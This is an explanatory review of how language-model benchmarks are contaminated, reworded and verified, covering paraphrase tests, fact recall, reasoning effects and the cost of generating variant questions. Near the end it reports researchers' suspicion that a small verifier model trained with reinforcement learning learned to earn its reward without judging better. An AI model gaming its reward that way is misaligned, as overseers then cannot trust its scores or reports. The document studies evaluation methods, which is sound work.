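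Sun and colleagues then tried 20 ways of reworking the tests, such as substituting synonyms, changing sentence structure, translating the questions and writing new ones based on them. They measured resistance, the share of reworked questions on which a model's result (right or wrong) was the same before and after contamination. No method had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks.

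That standard is demanding because a method could work well on four benchmarks and still fail it. Resistance also falls whenever fine-tuning changes an answer for unrelated reasons, including when a right answer becomes wrong. The result therefore shows that nobody can assume a reworded test is free of contamination, but it leaves open whether paraphrasing sometimes helps.

### When the training data already contains rewordings

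*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) discloses a problem with the training data for Soofi S, a model from a German consortium. The consortium published this data along with its results. One dataset was meant to contain paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks. Shortly after the release, outsiders found that it contained paraphrased questions, in English and German, from GPQA, a science test written by experts. The consortium had been reporting GPQA scores as a measure of the model's ability.

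The program that assembled the dataset included GPQA because it was labeled "train". Benchmarks often have separate parts for training and testing, but GPQA has only one part, which its hosting site labels "train" by default. Three other benchmarks were included because of similar labels, though the consortium hadn't reported scores on those.

Droste and colleagues tracked scores during training, and nothing looked wrong. On the hardest GPQA questions, accuracy rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 percent during the phase that included the paraphrases. In the same phase, the model gained 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and 18.3 on a programming test. These figures don't show how much of the 11-point gain on GPQA came from the leaked questions, because no second model had the same training without them.

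A paraphrase test would probably have missed the leak too. Soofi S had trained on rewordings, so a new one would have been about as familiar as the original. People found the leak only because they could read its training data.

The consortium removed the GPQA scores and now checks each dataset against a list of approved parts. It also screens its training data for word sequences shared with the tests. The list should prevent the same mistake, but the screening will catch few paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested several developers' filters on known pairs of test problems and training examples that pose the same task in different words. The best single filter removed 6.5 percent of the pairs.

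Such pairs are common. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, after its developers had filtered that data. They found at least one equivalent example for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, and for 76 percent of the problems from the competition site Codeforces.

These examples also help with questions they don't duplicate. The researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test built on short stories such as murder mysteries. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When only 4 in 10,000 training examples were duplicates, roughly the rate they estimated for real data, the unseen half still gained 10 or 11 points. Scores on a related detective test stayed flat, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing there, so that test could hardly have shown a transfer of skill. Training on similar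 texts that weren't duplicates had almost no effect.

If knowledge tests behave the same way, contamination can raise a model's score on questions it has never seen in any wording, and comparing originals with paraphrases won't reveal that gain. The evidence so far comes from programming and reasoning, where one method solves many problems. Learning one fact is less likely to help with another, since you can't infer what Moore believed from Maslow's theory.

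Contamination can't explain all the failures either. Faghih and colleagues found that models often answered paraphrases correctly after getting the original question wrong. If memorised questions were the only cause, rewording would turn right answers into wrong ones and seldom do the reverse.

The headline mismatch rate overstates how often rewording changes whether the model is right, because it also counts changes between a wrong answer and no attempt. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade across wordings on 21.8 percent of questions. But the model was right on only 9.1 percent of questions in their original wording and, by majority, on 6.8 percent. Even if these two groups had no questions in common, they would make up only 15.9 percent of the test. So on at least 5.9 percent of questions, the grade changed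 only between wrong and not attempted.

### Separating storage from recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, set out to find whether models lack the facts they get wrong or merely fail to reach them. The researchers, most of them at Google, drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The main tasks for it are:

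- Completion: the model gets the article up to the words "along with bassist" and continues it.
- Question in context: the model gets the same passage, followed by a question about the bassist's name.
- Direct question: with no passage, who was the bassist who formed the band with the three others?
- Reverse question: with no passage, which band did Paterson form with them?

The direct and reverse questions each come in two wordings, one close to Wikipedia's and one more conversational. Each of the four also has a multiple-choice version.

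The model answers each question eight times, and another model grades the answers. Let g(q) be the share of gradable answers to question q that are right. For a fact f, let E be the two tasks with the passage and Q the four questions without it. The definitions are then

f is stored if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E,

f is known if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q.

Calderon and colleagues turned off reasoning before the answer in the storage tasks, so that a model couldn't work out an answer it hadn't stored. For the knowledge questions, they tested models with and without reasoning.

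Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them without reasoning and 11 to 12 percent with it. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the models hadn't stored fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. Recall didn't improve as much, and at the larger sizes more of the errors were on facts the model had stored.

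Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes one task out of two, but as known only if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each task, with or without the passage, and the results were independent. It would appear to store 99 percent of facts (1 − 0.1²) and know 66 percent (0.9⁴), although its recall was no worse without the passage. Real results for the same fact tend to be correlated, so the distortion is smaller. For the facts it had stored, GPT-5 passed both direct questions, which run in the same direction as Wikipedia, 82.9 percent of the time, so it failed at least one about 17 percent of the time. It passed both reverse questions for 74 percent of stored facts.

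The passage may also contain clues to the answer. Calderon and colleagues rejected facts that seemed guessable, but a hundred words about a 1980s Glasgow band still narrow down the likely names. A model that completes the sentence correctly has stored something about the fact, but perhaps not the full link between the band and its bassist.

Wording made no detectable difference to overall success rates. The researchers compared wording close to Wikipedia with conversational wording in 104 tests, covering 13 models with and without reasoning, and none showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Because the tests compared overall rates, they would miss changes on individual questions if as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The result fits the small average losses on good paraphrases. It also means that the recall failures in this study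 come from what a question asks for, and hardly at all from its wording.

### Reversed questions and rare facts

The study's results on reversed questions bear on the reversal curse, a problem Berglund and colleagues named in 2023. They found that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. For example, a model can answer "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" but not "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Training on a sentence that mentions Oasis before the Boardwalk makes "the Boardwalk" more likely after "Oasis", but not necessarily the reverse. Later researchers attributed the curse to this one-way training or to a lack of reversed sentences in the data, and some proposed training on reversed text as well.

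Calderon and colleagues argue that the reverse link exists but is hard to use. When the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for 9 of the 13 models they were easier. A model with no link from the Boardwalk to Oasis should do badly on the reversed question with or without options.

However, the options may have made the reversed questions too easy. In the published example, one of the four bands listed is Friends Again, which can be ruled out because, according to the question, the founders had left it. Even so, the result suggests that multiple-choice tests miss much of the recall problem, because recognising an answer is easier than producing it.

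Controlled experiments suggest that a model can miss a fact in another wording because its training data stated the fact in only one. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They then trained the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half. When each biography had appeared in only one wording, the models could reproduce the text but answered almost none of the questions correctly. They answered most of them correctly when the biographies had appeared in several wordings with the sentences in different orders.

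Analysis of the models' internal states suggests that a model trained on a single wording can learn to predict someone's university from all the words that come before it, such as the birthday and home town. It never has to connect the university to the name alone, which is all that a question provides. Varied wordings break up the fixed sequence, so the name becomes the only reliable clue.

Real facts seem to follow a similar pattern, since people write about famous subjects in many ways and about obscure ones in few. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3 percent of those from the obscure ones. This supports the biography experiments only indirectly, because page views measure how many people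 read about a subject, not how many different ways the training data describes it.

### Associations between phrases and answers

A model learns by predicting how text continues, so it learns which answers tend to follow which phrases. This helps when the frequent answer is the right one, as it usually is. If a question resembles a familiar one but has a different answer, the model gives the familiar answer, even though it may have stored everything it needs for the right one.

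Failed recall and association can produce the same score, but the errors and the effect of listing options should differ. A model that can't recall a fact has no particular wrong answer to give, so its errors should vary, and a list of options should help. A model that relies on an association should keep giving the same wrong answer, and a list that contains that answer should help less.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) reports errors of the second kind. It compares how consistently 16 models answer a question in different contexts with how often they are right. On some questions, the models are consistent and wrong, which suggests that they all learned a false belief or common misconception from similar training data. However, the study looks only at the models' behaviour, so it can't trace the errors to particular phrases in the training data or rule out a mistake in the answer key,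 which would produce the same pattern.

The same study finds that most of SimpleQA falls into a different region, which it labels "unlearned". That label may be too strong, because models recover some SimpleQA answers when they reason first.

HellaSwag-Pro tests this more directly, because two of its question types make the usual ending a wrong answer. In one of them, scenario refinement, open models' English scores stayed near 50 percent even with written reasoning and worked examples. Such scores are expected if models choose endings by association, although some of the questions may be faulty.

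With negative transformation, by contrast, most of the failures under likelihood scoring disappeared once the models were given worked examples and allowed to reason, so a model can avoid relying on the association when the task is clear.

### Training on paraphrases

If a change to the model or the prompt removes the errors, how it does so can help identify their cause. *RoParQ* fine-tuned three small models to answer consistently across wordings. Its questions come from MMLU, ARC and two other benchmarks, and each has three versions: the original, a paraphrase by Google's Gemini and one by Anthropic's Claude. The set includes only questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered reliably in one or two of the three wordings.

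The measure of consistency starts with a model's accuracy on each wording of a question, over different orders of the options. It takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies, averages this over all questions, and reports

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation).

A higher score means steadier answers. Raising 2 to the power of minus the score gives the standard deviation back, which is easier to interpret. For the general-knowledge questions, the results are:

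| Model | Accuracy before → after (%) | Standard deviation before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1 → 79.8 | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 → 73.5 | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2 → 82.1 | 13.9 → 13.2 |

All three became steadier and slightly more accurate. On the mathematics questions, however, Llama became steadier but lost 5 points of accuracy, while Mistral gained 6 points and became less steady.

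Llama's larger improvement may be partly due to how the questions were chosen, because they are the ones it had answered inconsistently. Almost any further training would change which questions are borderline for Llama, so the chosen questions would no longer be the ones it answers least consistently. Mistral and Qwen, which were not used to choose the questions, improved less.

Besides showing the model paraphrases, the training required it to restate the question, write its own paraphrase and check that the same option still held. The gain could come from seeing several wordings, from the extra reasoning, or from practice on questions from the same benchmarks, which can raise scores on unseen questions, as it did for MuSR.

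Training on about 2,200 general-knowledge questions is unlikely to have taught the models the facts behind other questions, so the result suggests failed recall or association rather than missing knowledge. It doesn't show which of those two is responsible. Training one model on the checking routine with a single wording, and another on several wordings without the routine, could help distinguish them.

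### Voting over several wordings

Asking a question in several wordings and taking the most common answer should help if the model has stored the fact and recalls it more often than it gives any one wrong answer. It should not help if a strong association leads the model to the same wrong answer in most wordings, because that answer would win the vote. If the model has memorised the original question through contamination, voting could lower the score, because the original wording gets only one vote.

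Faghih and colleagues published the accuracy of such votes for 13 models. Averaged over the models, the changes from the accuracy on the original wording are:

| Test | Average over all wordings (points) | Majority vote (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −5.2 | −1.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | −2.9 | −1.9 |

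Voting across wordings recovered most of the loss on GSM8K but on average never beat the original wording. For facts it made almost no difference. That result is weaker evidence against failed recall than it seems, because the researchers graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted and then took the most common grade, not the most common answer. Suppose a model names the right person in four wordings out of ten and a different wrong person in each of the other six. The right person would win a vote between names, with four votes to one for each wrong name, but the most common grade would be "incorrect", by six to four.

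Voting helped in mathematics, where the vote was between the numerical answers themselves. A fair test of voting on facts would group answers that mean the same thing and then count the answers in each group.

Faghih and colleagues count the questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording, and treat these as knowledge that it has but retrieves unreliably. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each wording gives the model another chance, especially where only a few answers are plausible. When they had a model paraphrase a question for itself, it recovered some of this knowledge, which is consistent with the model knowing a fact but failing to recall it.

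### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning helps models most on questions where their recall is weakest. In the study of Wikipedia facts, it raised GPT-5's success on stored facts by 19 points for reversed questions and 12 for direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. It also let models with built-in reasoning get right 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall without it, compared with at most about 20 percent of the facts they hadn't stored. This difference suggests that reasoning helps models recall stored facts and doesn't just let them work out answers from other knowledge, although a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related ones it would reason from.

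Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked into why it helps with facts that need no working out. Their most surprising experiment replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. These are the shares of questions that the model answered correctly in a single attempt:

| Before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
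|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

The filler gave about three quarters of the benefit of real reasoning on the first test (5.6 of 7.3 points) and nearly nine tenths on the second (9.7 of 11.2). A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so more tokens allow more computation before it answers. Using the sentence only once helped less, which indicates that length matters, not just the switch into reasoning mode. The benefit on SimpleQA-Verified shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

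The content of the reasoning also matters, especially when the model gets many attempts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini gave a wrong name without reasoning and the right one after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted related facts like these from the reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and added the rest to the question with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning over many attempts, while filler of the same length did clearly worse.

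False facts in the reasoning have the opposite effect. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41 percent of answers were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, and 26 percent when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question.

These results support failed recall more strongly than the other two explanations. Meaningless filler adds no information, so the extra right answers must come from something already in the model. A model shouldn't need the extra computation to answer a test question it has memorised. Association remains possible, since more computation might also help a model suppress a tempting wrong answer, and neither study separates the two effects.

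Asking a model to reason may not be enough to make it consistently right. Gemini and GPT-5, which were trained to reason, became more likely to get a question right consistently when they reasoned. The Gemma 3 models from 4 to 27 billion parameters were only told to think step by step. They became more likely to be right at least once in eight tries but less likely to be right nearly every time, so reasoning seems mainly to have made their answers more varied.

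## How are variant questions generated and checked, and what does that cost?

Most builders of variant benchmarks have a language model write candidate questions and then discard the bad ones. Human checking for HellaSwag-Pro cost about 4.3 RMB (60 US cents) per question kept. Where a program can compute the right answer, further variants cost almost nothing once the program exists. But no program can compute the answer to a commonsense question, such as what a woman standing at a barbell will do next, so these questions still depend on someone's judgment.

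### The pipeline

Generate-then-verify pipelines differ in detail, but they generally follow these steps:

1. Choose an original question and a type of variant, such as negation.
2. Give a language model the question, the rule for that type and a few worked examples, and have it write one or more candidates.
3. Check each candidate. It has to follow the rule, make sense and have exactly one right answer, which has to match the key.
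4. Keep the candidates that pass. If none does, try again, perhaps with a note on what went wrong, and give up after a fixed number of attempts.
5. Have people check a random sample of the kept variants, to estimate how many bad ones got through.

The yield is the share of candidates that pass step 3. The sample in step 5 contains only kept variants, so it can't show how many good candidates the check rejected. Giving up in step 4 also changes the benchmark by removing questions that are hard to rewrite.

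### Human checking in HellaSwag-Pro

Li and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen-Max a rule and examples for each of the seven types of variant. Some rules were meant to avoid giving away the answer. In reverse conversion, for example, the wrong scenes had to be about as long as the right one and contain nothing supernatural. For this type and for causal inference, Qwen-Max wrote five wrong options instead of three, so that the weakest could be dropped. When a scene was too short to shuffle into an ordering question, Qwen-Max added a few sentences to continue the story, so some of these variants test the order of events that are not in the original.

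Some candidates didn't fit the definition of their type. Others had several right answers, or wrong answers that were too easy to rule out. Others described an invalid scene. Invalid scenes were especially common in scenario refinement, which may help explain why open models' scores on that type stayed low even with written reasoning.

Annotators reviewed 24,260 candidate variants and kept 11,200 (46 percent). The researchers then checked 100 of the kept variants and found that 95 followed the guidelines. At that rate, about 560 variants in the whole set would be faulty, though with a sample of 100, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent.

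The share of valid candidates may be well above 46 percent, because 11,200 is exactly seven variants for each of 1,600 originals. Suppose Qwen-Max wrote one variant of each type for about 3,466 originals (24,260 ÷ 7), and the researchers kept only the originals for which all seven were valid. Then 46 percent of the originals would have been kept, and if the seven variants passed or failed independently, about 90 percent of the candidates would have been valid (0.46^(1/7)). Li and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at the total of 11,200.

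The share of items kept also depends on how demanding the task is. The same annotators kept 12,287 of the 12,960 new Chinese originals (95 percent), after Qwen-Max had scored its own endings and discarded the worst. In a later round, a model rewrote wrong endings to fool other models, and the annotators kept only 2,451 of 5,209 (47 percent).

### The cost of a kept variant

Let g be the cost of generating a candidate, c the cost of checking it and y the yield. Keeping one variant takes 1 ÷ y candidates on average, so

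cost per kept variant = (g + c) ÷ y.

Li and colleagues paid annotators 23 RMB an hour, an average of 1.98 RMB per question across all their tasks, or about five minutes' work. With a yield of 0.46, checking alone costs 1.98 ÷ 0.46, or 4.3 RMB per kept variant, and about 48,000 RMB for the whole set. If the 1.98 RMB refers to finished questions instead of checked candidates, checking costs only 1.98 RMB per kept variant. They don't publish the cost of generation, but generating a few hundred words with a model normally costs far less than paying a person for five minutes.

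When checking is the main expense, a better generator can lower the cost per kept variant even if it costs more to run. For example, if a stronger model raises the cost of writing each candidate, g, from 0.05 to 0.50 RMB and the yield from 46 to 70 percent, the cost per kept variant falls from 4.4 to 3.5 RMB.

A cheap first filter can also reduce the cost per kept variant. If 460 of 1,000 candidates are valid, a filter that costs 0.10 RMB per candidate might remove 300 of the bad ones and, by mistake, 30 of the good ones. People would then check the remaining 670 at 1.98 RMB each and keep 430. The total would be about 1,427 RMB, or 3.3 RMB per kept variant. In *SAGE*, Li and colleagues train small models to both write and check the variants.

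### Programs that compute the answer

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, avoid having to check the answer to every new question. For each original mathematics question, GPT-5 writes a template, a program that fills its gaps and another program that works out the answer. In their simplest example, Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, and the question is how many remain:

- Template: one person has n apples and gives k to another. How many remain?
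- Generator: pick two different names and whole numbers with 0 < k < n < 100.
- Answer program: check these conditions and return n − k.

Both programs must run without errors, and a language model checks the finished questions for contradictions and ambiguity. The answer program must also return the known answer for the original values, so here 5 and 2 must give 3. If a check fails, GPT-5 gets a description of the failure and tries again, up to 20 times.

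Matching the known answer is strong evidence but not proof. A faulty program that returned k + 1 would also give 3 for Alice's apples and be wrong for most other numbers. Six PhD-level auditors therefore solved 220 questions based on competition problems without seeing the code, and they accepted all of them. Eleven merely repeated an original for which GPT-5 had found no working programs, which leaves 209 new ones. With no errors among 209, the highest error rate p that is still plausible at the 95 percent level satisfies

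(1 − p)²⁰⁹ = 0.05,

which gives 1.4 percent.

Writing the programs cost about $100 for the 1,319 school problems in GSM8K, or 8 cents each, and about $11 for each problem from AIME, an American competition for high-school students. After that, each new variant takes one run of a program. The cost per variant is the cost of the programs divided by the number of variants, so an AIME variant costs $5.50 if there are two and 11 cents if there are a hundred. But all hundred share any fault in the programs, and they all test the same method.

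Cheng and colleagues also made harder variants by changing the calculation, for example by having Alice buy more apples afterwards. These variants had no known answer to check against, so a model judged whether the computed answer was right. Expert auditors at first accepted 1,733 of 2,299, or 75 percent. The rest included programs that went wrong at boundary values, wording that could be read two ways and numbers that made the problem trivial. Repairs raised the accepted share to 95 percent. Having a known answer is probably one reason the simpler variants did so much better, though they were also easier to write.

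Sixteen models took the simpler variants:

| Test | Originals (%) | Variants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard but less widely used) | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2 | 72.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5 | 70.3 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with the specific AIME problems, especially the older ones. However, a variant can have a correct answer key and still be harder than its original. One variant replaces an eight-sided figure with a twelve-sided one, which requires working through cases with up to six coloured corners instead of four. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 14-point loss is about four problems, and a few harder variants would lower all 16 models' scores together. Variants written by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced similar losses, which makes an unlucky choice of numbers a less likely explanation. Some of the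 originals may still have had unusually convenient numbers.

### Checking against a known proof

Many advanced problems ask for a proof, so no program can compute the answer. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) uses 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, along with their official solutions. Some of the paper's variants only rename the variables. A program swaps the names, so nobody has to check whether the answer still holds.

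Their other variants change the problem but keep the method. OpenAI's o3 breaks the official solution into steps and labels each with its method. It then replaces one of the mathematical objects, carries the change through every step, and writes the question that the new solution answers.

In a small trial outside the Putnam, the original problem uses 617n ≡ 943n (mod 18), where ≡ means both sides leave the same remainder when divided by 18. The variant uses 73n ≡ 293n (mod 24). This changes the smallest positive solution from 9 to 6, but the method is still to subtract one side from the other and then remove common factors.

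Five separate runs of o3 check each Putnam variant, and each run is given the original problem, its official solution, the list of methods, the new problem and the new solution. All five must approve the variant in two consecutive rounds, and o3 repairs it whenever a run rejects it. Of the 1,051 variants, 64 needed repair and all eventually passed. People then examined a tenth of the accepted variants and found no serious errors. This apparent yield of 100 percent isn't comparable with the 46 percent in HellaSwag-Pro, because a repaired variant still counts as the same candidate.

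Hao and colleagues argue that checking a finished proof is easier than finding one, so a judge needn't be able to solve the problem. That is reasonable, but the official answer is for the original problem. The variant has a new answer, and the only proof of it comes from the pipeline itself. The judges can use the official solution to see what each step should look like, but they still have to detect any mistake in the new version.

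The researchers put the chance of a flawed variant getting through at less than one in ten billion. They treat the five judges as independent, but all five are the same model and will often make the same mistake. The assumed error rate of 4 percent also comes from 25 rejected variants, one of which the judges had rejected wrongly, so it measures how often they reject good variants rather than how often they accept bad ones.

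Variants that keep the original's solution method can also differ from it in difficulty. Another model compared each pair without being told which problem was the original, and rated 487 of the 1,051 variants as harder. Across all pairs, the 18 models in the study averaged 28 percent on the originals and about 10 points less on the variants, a drop of about a third. On the 537 pairs rated equally hard, they averaged 21.5 percent on the originals and 3.4 points less on the variants, a drop of about a sixth.

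### What the original key settles for commonsense questions

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that commonsense and conceptual questions need a source of right answers other than a program. To extend their method to GPQA, the expert-written science test, they had language models confirm the answers. The 16 models averaged 79.3 percent on 198 originals and 79.4 percent on 871 variants. These near-equal scores may overstate the models' robustness, because checking answers with language models may have favoured variants that models find easy.

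In mathematics, computing the right number also shows that every other number is wrong. A multiple-choice question about everyday life offers no such shortcut, because somebody has to judge each option. For the seven types in HellaSwag-Pro, the original answer key settles only part of the matter:

| Type | What follows from the original key | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Problem restatement | Which ending is right | Whether the new wording keeps the meaning |
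| Sentence ordering | One order that works | Whether another order works too |
| Reverse conversion | One scene that fits | Whether any of the new scenes fits as well |
| Negative transformation | That the usual ending is a wrong answer | Whether the two new actions are plausible and the correct option is not |
| Causal inference | What happened | The right reason and all the wrong ones |
| Scenario refinement | Nothing certain, since the facts have changed | Every ending, in the new scene |
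| Critical testing | Nothing certain, since the facts have changed | Whether all four endings are now wrong |

A proof wouldn't help much here. A judge can check whether one line of algebra follows from another, but "she wouldn't pull the barbell forward" rests only on experience with people and gyms. Adding judges is useful for showing how many share an opinion, but they may all have the same blind spot.

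### Answers from stored facts and documents

Factual questions are easier, because a knowledge base can supply the answer. It stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, country of citizenship, France). *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to turn these facts into questions with fixed grammar rules, without a language model. Linking facts produces longer questions, such as "Where was the head of government of Marie Curie's country of citizenship born?" The researchers produced 1.25 million of these to train models, but the same method could be used to build a test.

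The rules guarantee that the answer matches the stored facts, but those facts may be wrong or out of date. For example, the published answer to the Curie question is Bordères, the birthplace of François Bayrou, who stopped being France's prime minister in September 2025.

*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) reports notable errors in Wikidata, a large public knowledge base. If a wrong entry is used as the answer key, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. The researchers instead used another knowledge base, YAGO, and wrote one question template for each relation, such as "What awards has [S] won?" They also chose one standard name for each answer, so "PSG" becomes "Paris Saint-Germain".

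A template fixes how a question is worded. For more variety, *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) uses a GPT model to write several questions about one fact, such as the discovery of DNA's double helix in 1953. The questions cover the fact's definition, role, context and application, so they are closer to changed-form variants than template questions are. But the GPT model also writes the knowledge base, so its factual errors can end up in the answer key.

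Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, start from Wikipedia sentences that cite a source. They built the test for systems that look up documents before answering, but they also give it to models without documents. The procedure is:

1. Rewrite the sentence so that it makes sense on its own.
2. Have a model check that the cited document supports it. Some documents fail because the page is offline or the evidence is in a video.
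3. Break the sentence into subject-relation-object facts and hide one name, which becomes the answer.
4. Turn the remaining facts into a question, one fact at a time.
5. Have a model check that only one answer fits, then tidy up the wording.

The same facts can produce up to three forms of question. One asks for the hidden name directly. Another requires the model to work out a second fact first. The third contains a false assumption that the model should reject, such as one that places a fossil in Peru. Fixed rules also reword details, for example by replacing a date with "9 months ago". These are new questions, not variants of a published benchmark, but a researcher could compare a model's answers across the three forms in much the same way.

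GPT-4.1 mini produced 1,838 questions in 16 hours for about $18. Students then checked 200 of them and accepted 189, or 94.5 percent. Of the other 11, ten were badly formed and one had more than one right answer.

| Project | Source of the right answer | Cost per new question | Accepted in a human audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag-Pro | Annotators' judgment | $0.60 for checking | 95 of 100 |
| VeRA, GSM8K | Answer program | $0.04 with two variants per original | No expert audit |
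| VeRA, AIME | Answer program | $5.50 with two variants per original | 120 of 120 |
| IRB | Wikipedia sentence and its source | $0.01 | 189 of 200 |

IRB's questions cost about one sixtieth as much as HellaSwag-Pro's and did about equally well in the audits, although the two audits used different criteria. IRB saves almost all of this money by not having a person check every question. At HellaSwag-Pro's rate of 1.98 RMB (about 28 cents) per question, checking all of IRB's questions would raise the cost per kept question from 1 cent to about 31 cents ((0.01 + 0.28) ÷ 0.945).

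## Can small trained models do the generating and checking?

Small trained models can write and check variants for about 2 US cents each, but only after people have labelled thousands of examples to train them. Some of the variants are faulty or too easy to test the knowledge in the original question. The evidence comes from SAGE, a system that some of the HellaSwag-Pro researchers published in May 2026. It uses two language models with 0.6 billion parameters each, about a hundredth the size of many models in the tests above. VariantGen writes variants of the seven HellaSwag-Pro types, and VariantQual selects which to keep. Together they turned 2,400 HellaSwag questions into 16,800 variants.

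### The verifier

VariantQual reads the original question, the variant, both answer keys and the intended type of variant. It applies three criteria:

- Type compliance: the variant follows the rule for its type.
- Label correctness: the answer marked as correct really is correct.
- Answer uniqueness: no other option is also correct.

VariantQual scores a variant 1 if it meets all three criteria and 0 otherwise. It also outputs one of eight fixed explanations, one for each combination of criteria met and missed.

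The researchers compared two ways of deciding whether a variant is valid. In the joint version, the model gives a single score for all three criteria together. In the separate version, it judges each criterion in its own prompt, and a variant passes only if all three answers are yes. They compared the versions by AUC, the chance that a valid variant gets a higher score than an invalid one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50 percent. The joint version reached 79.1 percent and the separate version 64.6 percent.

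The researchers suggest that the separate version may rely too heavily on particular criteria. Errors also accumulate across its three checks. If each check wrongly rejected 10 percent of valid variants, independently of the others, only 73 percent of valid variants would pass all three (0.9³). Three checks should also catch more invalid variants, but the lower AUC indicates that this didn't make up for the valid ones lost.

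VariantQual was trained on 10,096 human-labelled variants and tested on another 1,124. The joint version matched the human label on 90.2 percent of the test variants. It accepted 94.5 percent of the valid ones, but it seems to have accepted more than a third of the invalid ones too.

Both SAGE models started as Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, and the researchers fine-tuned them with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction. For a weight matrix W, the new matrix is

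W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows. SAGE uses r = 8 and α = 16. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, B and A together contain 16,384 numbers, or 1.6 percent as many as W. This is one reason the training was cheap.

The researchers also tried to improve VariantQual with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates various outputs and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a reward. Accuracy fell from 90.21 to 90.12 percent, so they kept the earlier version. They suspect that the model learned to earn the reward without judging better. But the difference is one answer out of 1,124, so the extra training may have had no effect.

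### The generator

The researchers first fine-tuned VariantGen to imitate 5,039 variants that the HellaSwag-Pro annotators had accepted, and kept another 561 for testing. The total of 5,600 matches the English half of HellaSwag-Pro (800 originals with seven variants each). The prompt contains the original question, the rule for the variant type and three worked examples.

Imitation only shows the model good variants, so it never learns which of its own attempts are bad. In the second stage, VariantGen wrote eight candidates for each of 7,000 prompts, and VariantQual's verdict served as the reward. The training method, GRPO, compares each candidate with the others for the same prompt. If candidate i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

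Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards.

Suppose VariantGen writes eight negations of the barbell question and VariantQual accepts six:

- Mean reward: 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75
- Standard deviation: √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433
- Advantage of each accepted candidate: (1 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433 = 0.58
- Advantage of each rejected candidate: (0 − 0.75) ÷ 0.433 = −1.73

Training then makes the tokens of accepted candidates more likely and those of rejected ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If VariantQual accepts only two of the eight, each accepted candidate has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58, so accepted candidates get more weight when they are rare. If all eight get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

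Two limits keep the model from changing too quickly. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the candidate. For each token, training maximises

min(ρ × Aᵢ, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × Aᵢ) − 0.04 × KL,

where clip keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good token has become 20 percent more likely, this removes the incentive to raise its probability further in the same update. KL measures how far the model has moved from its fine-tuned starting point.

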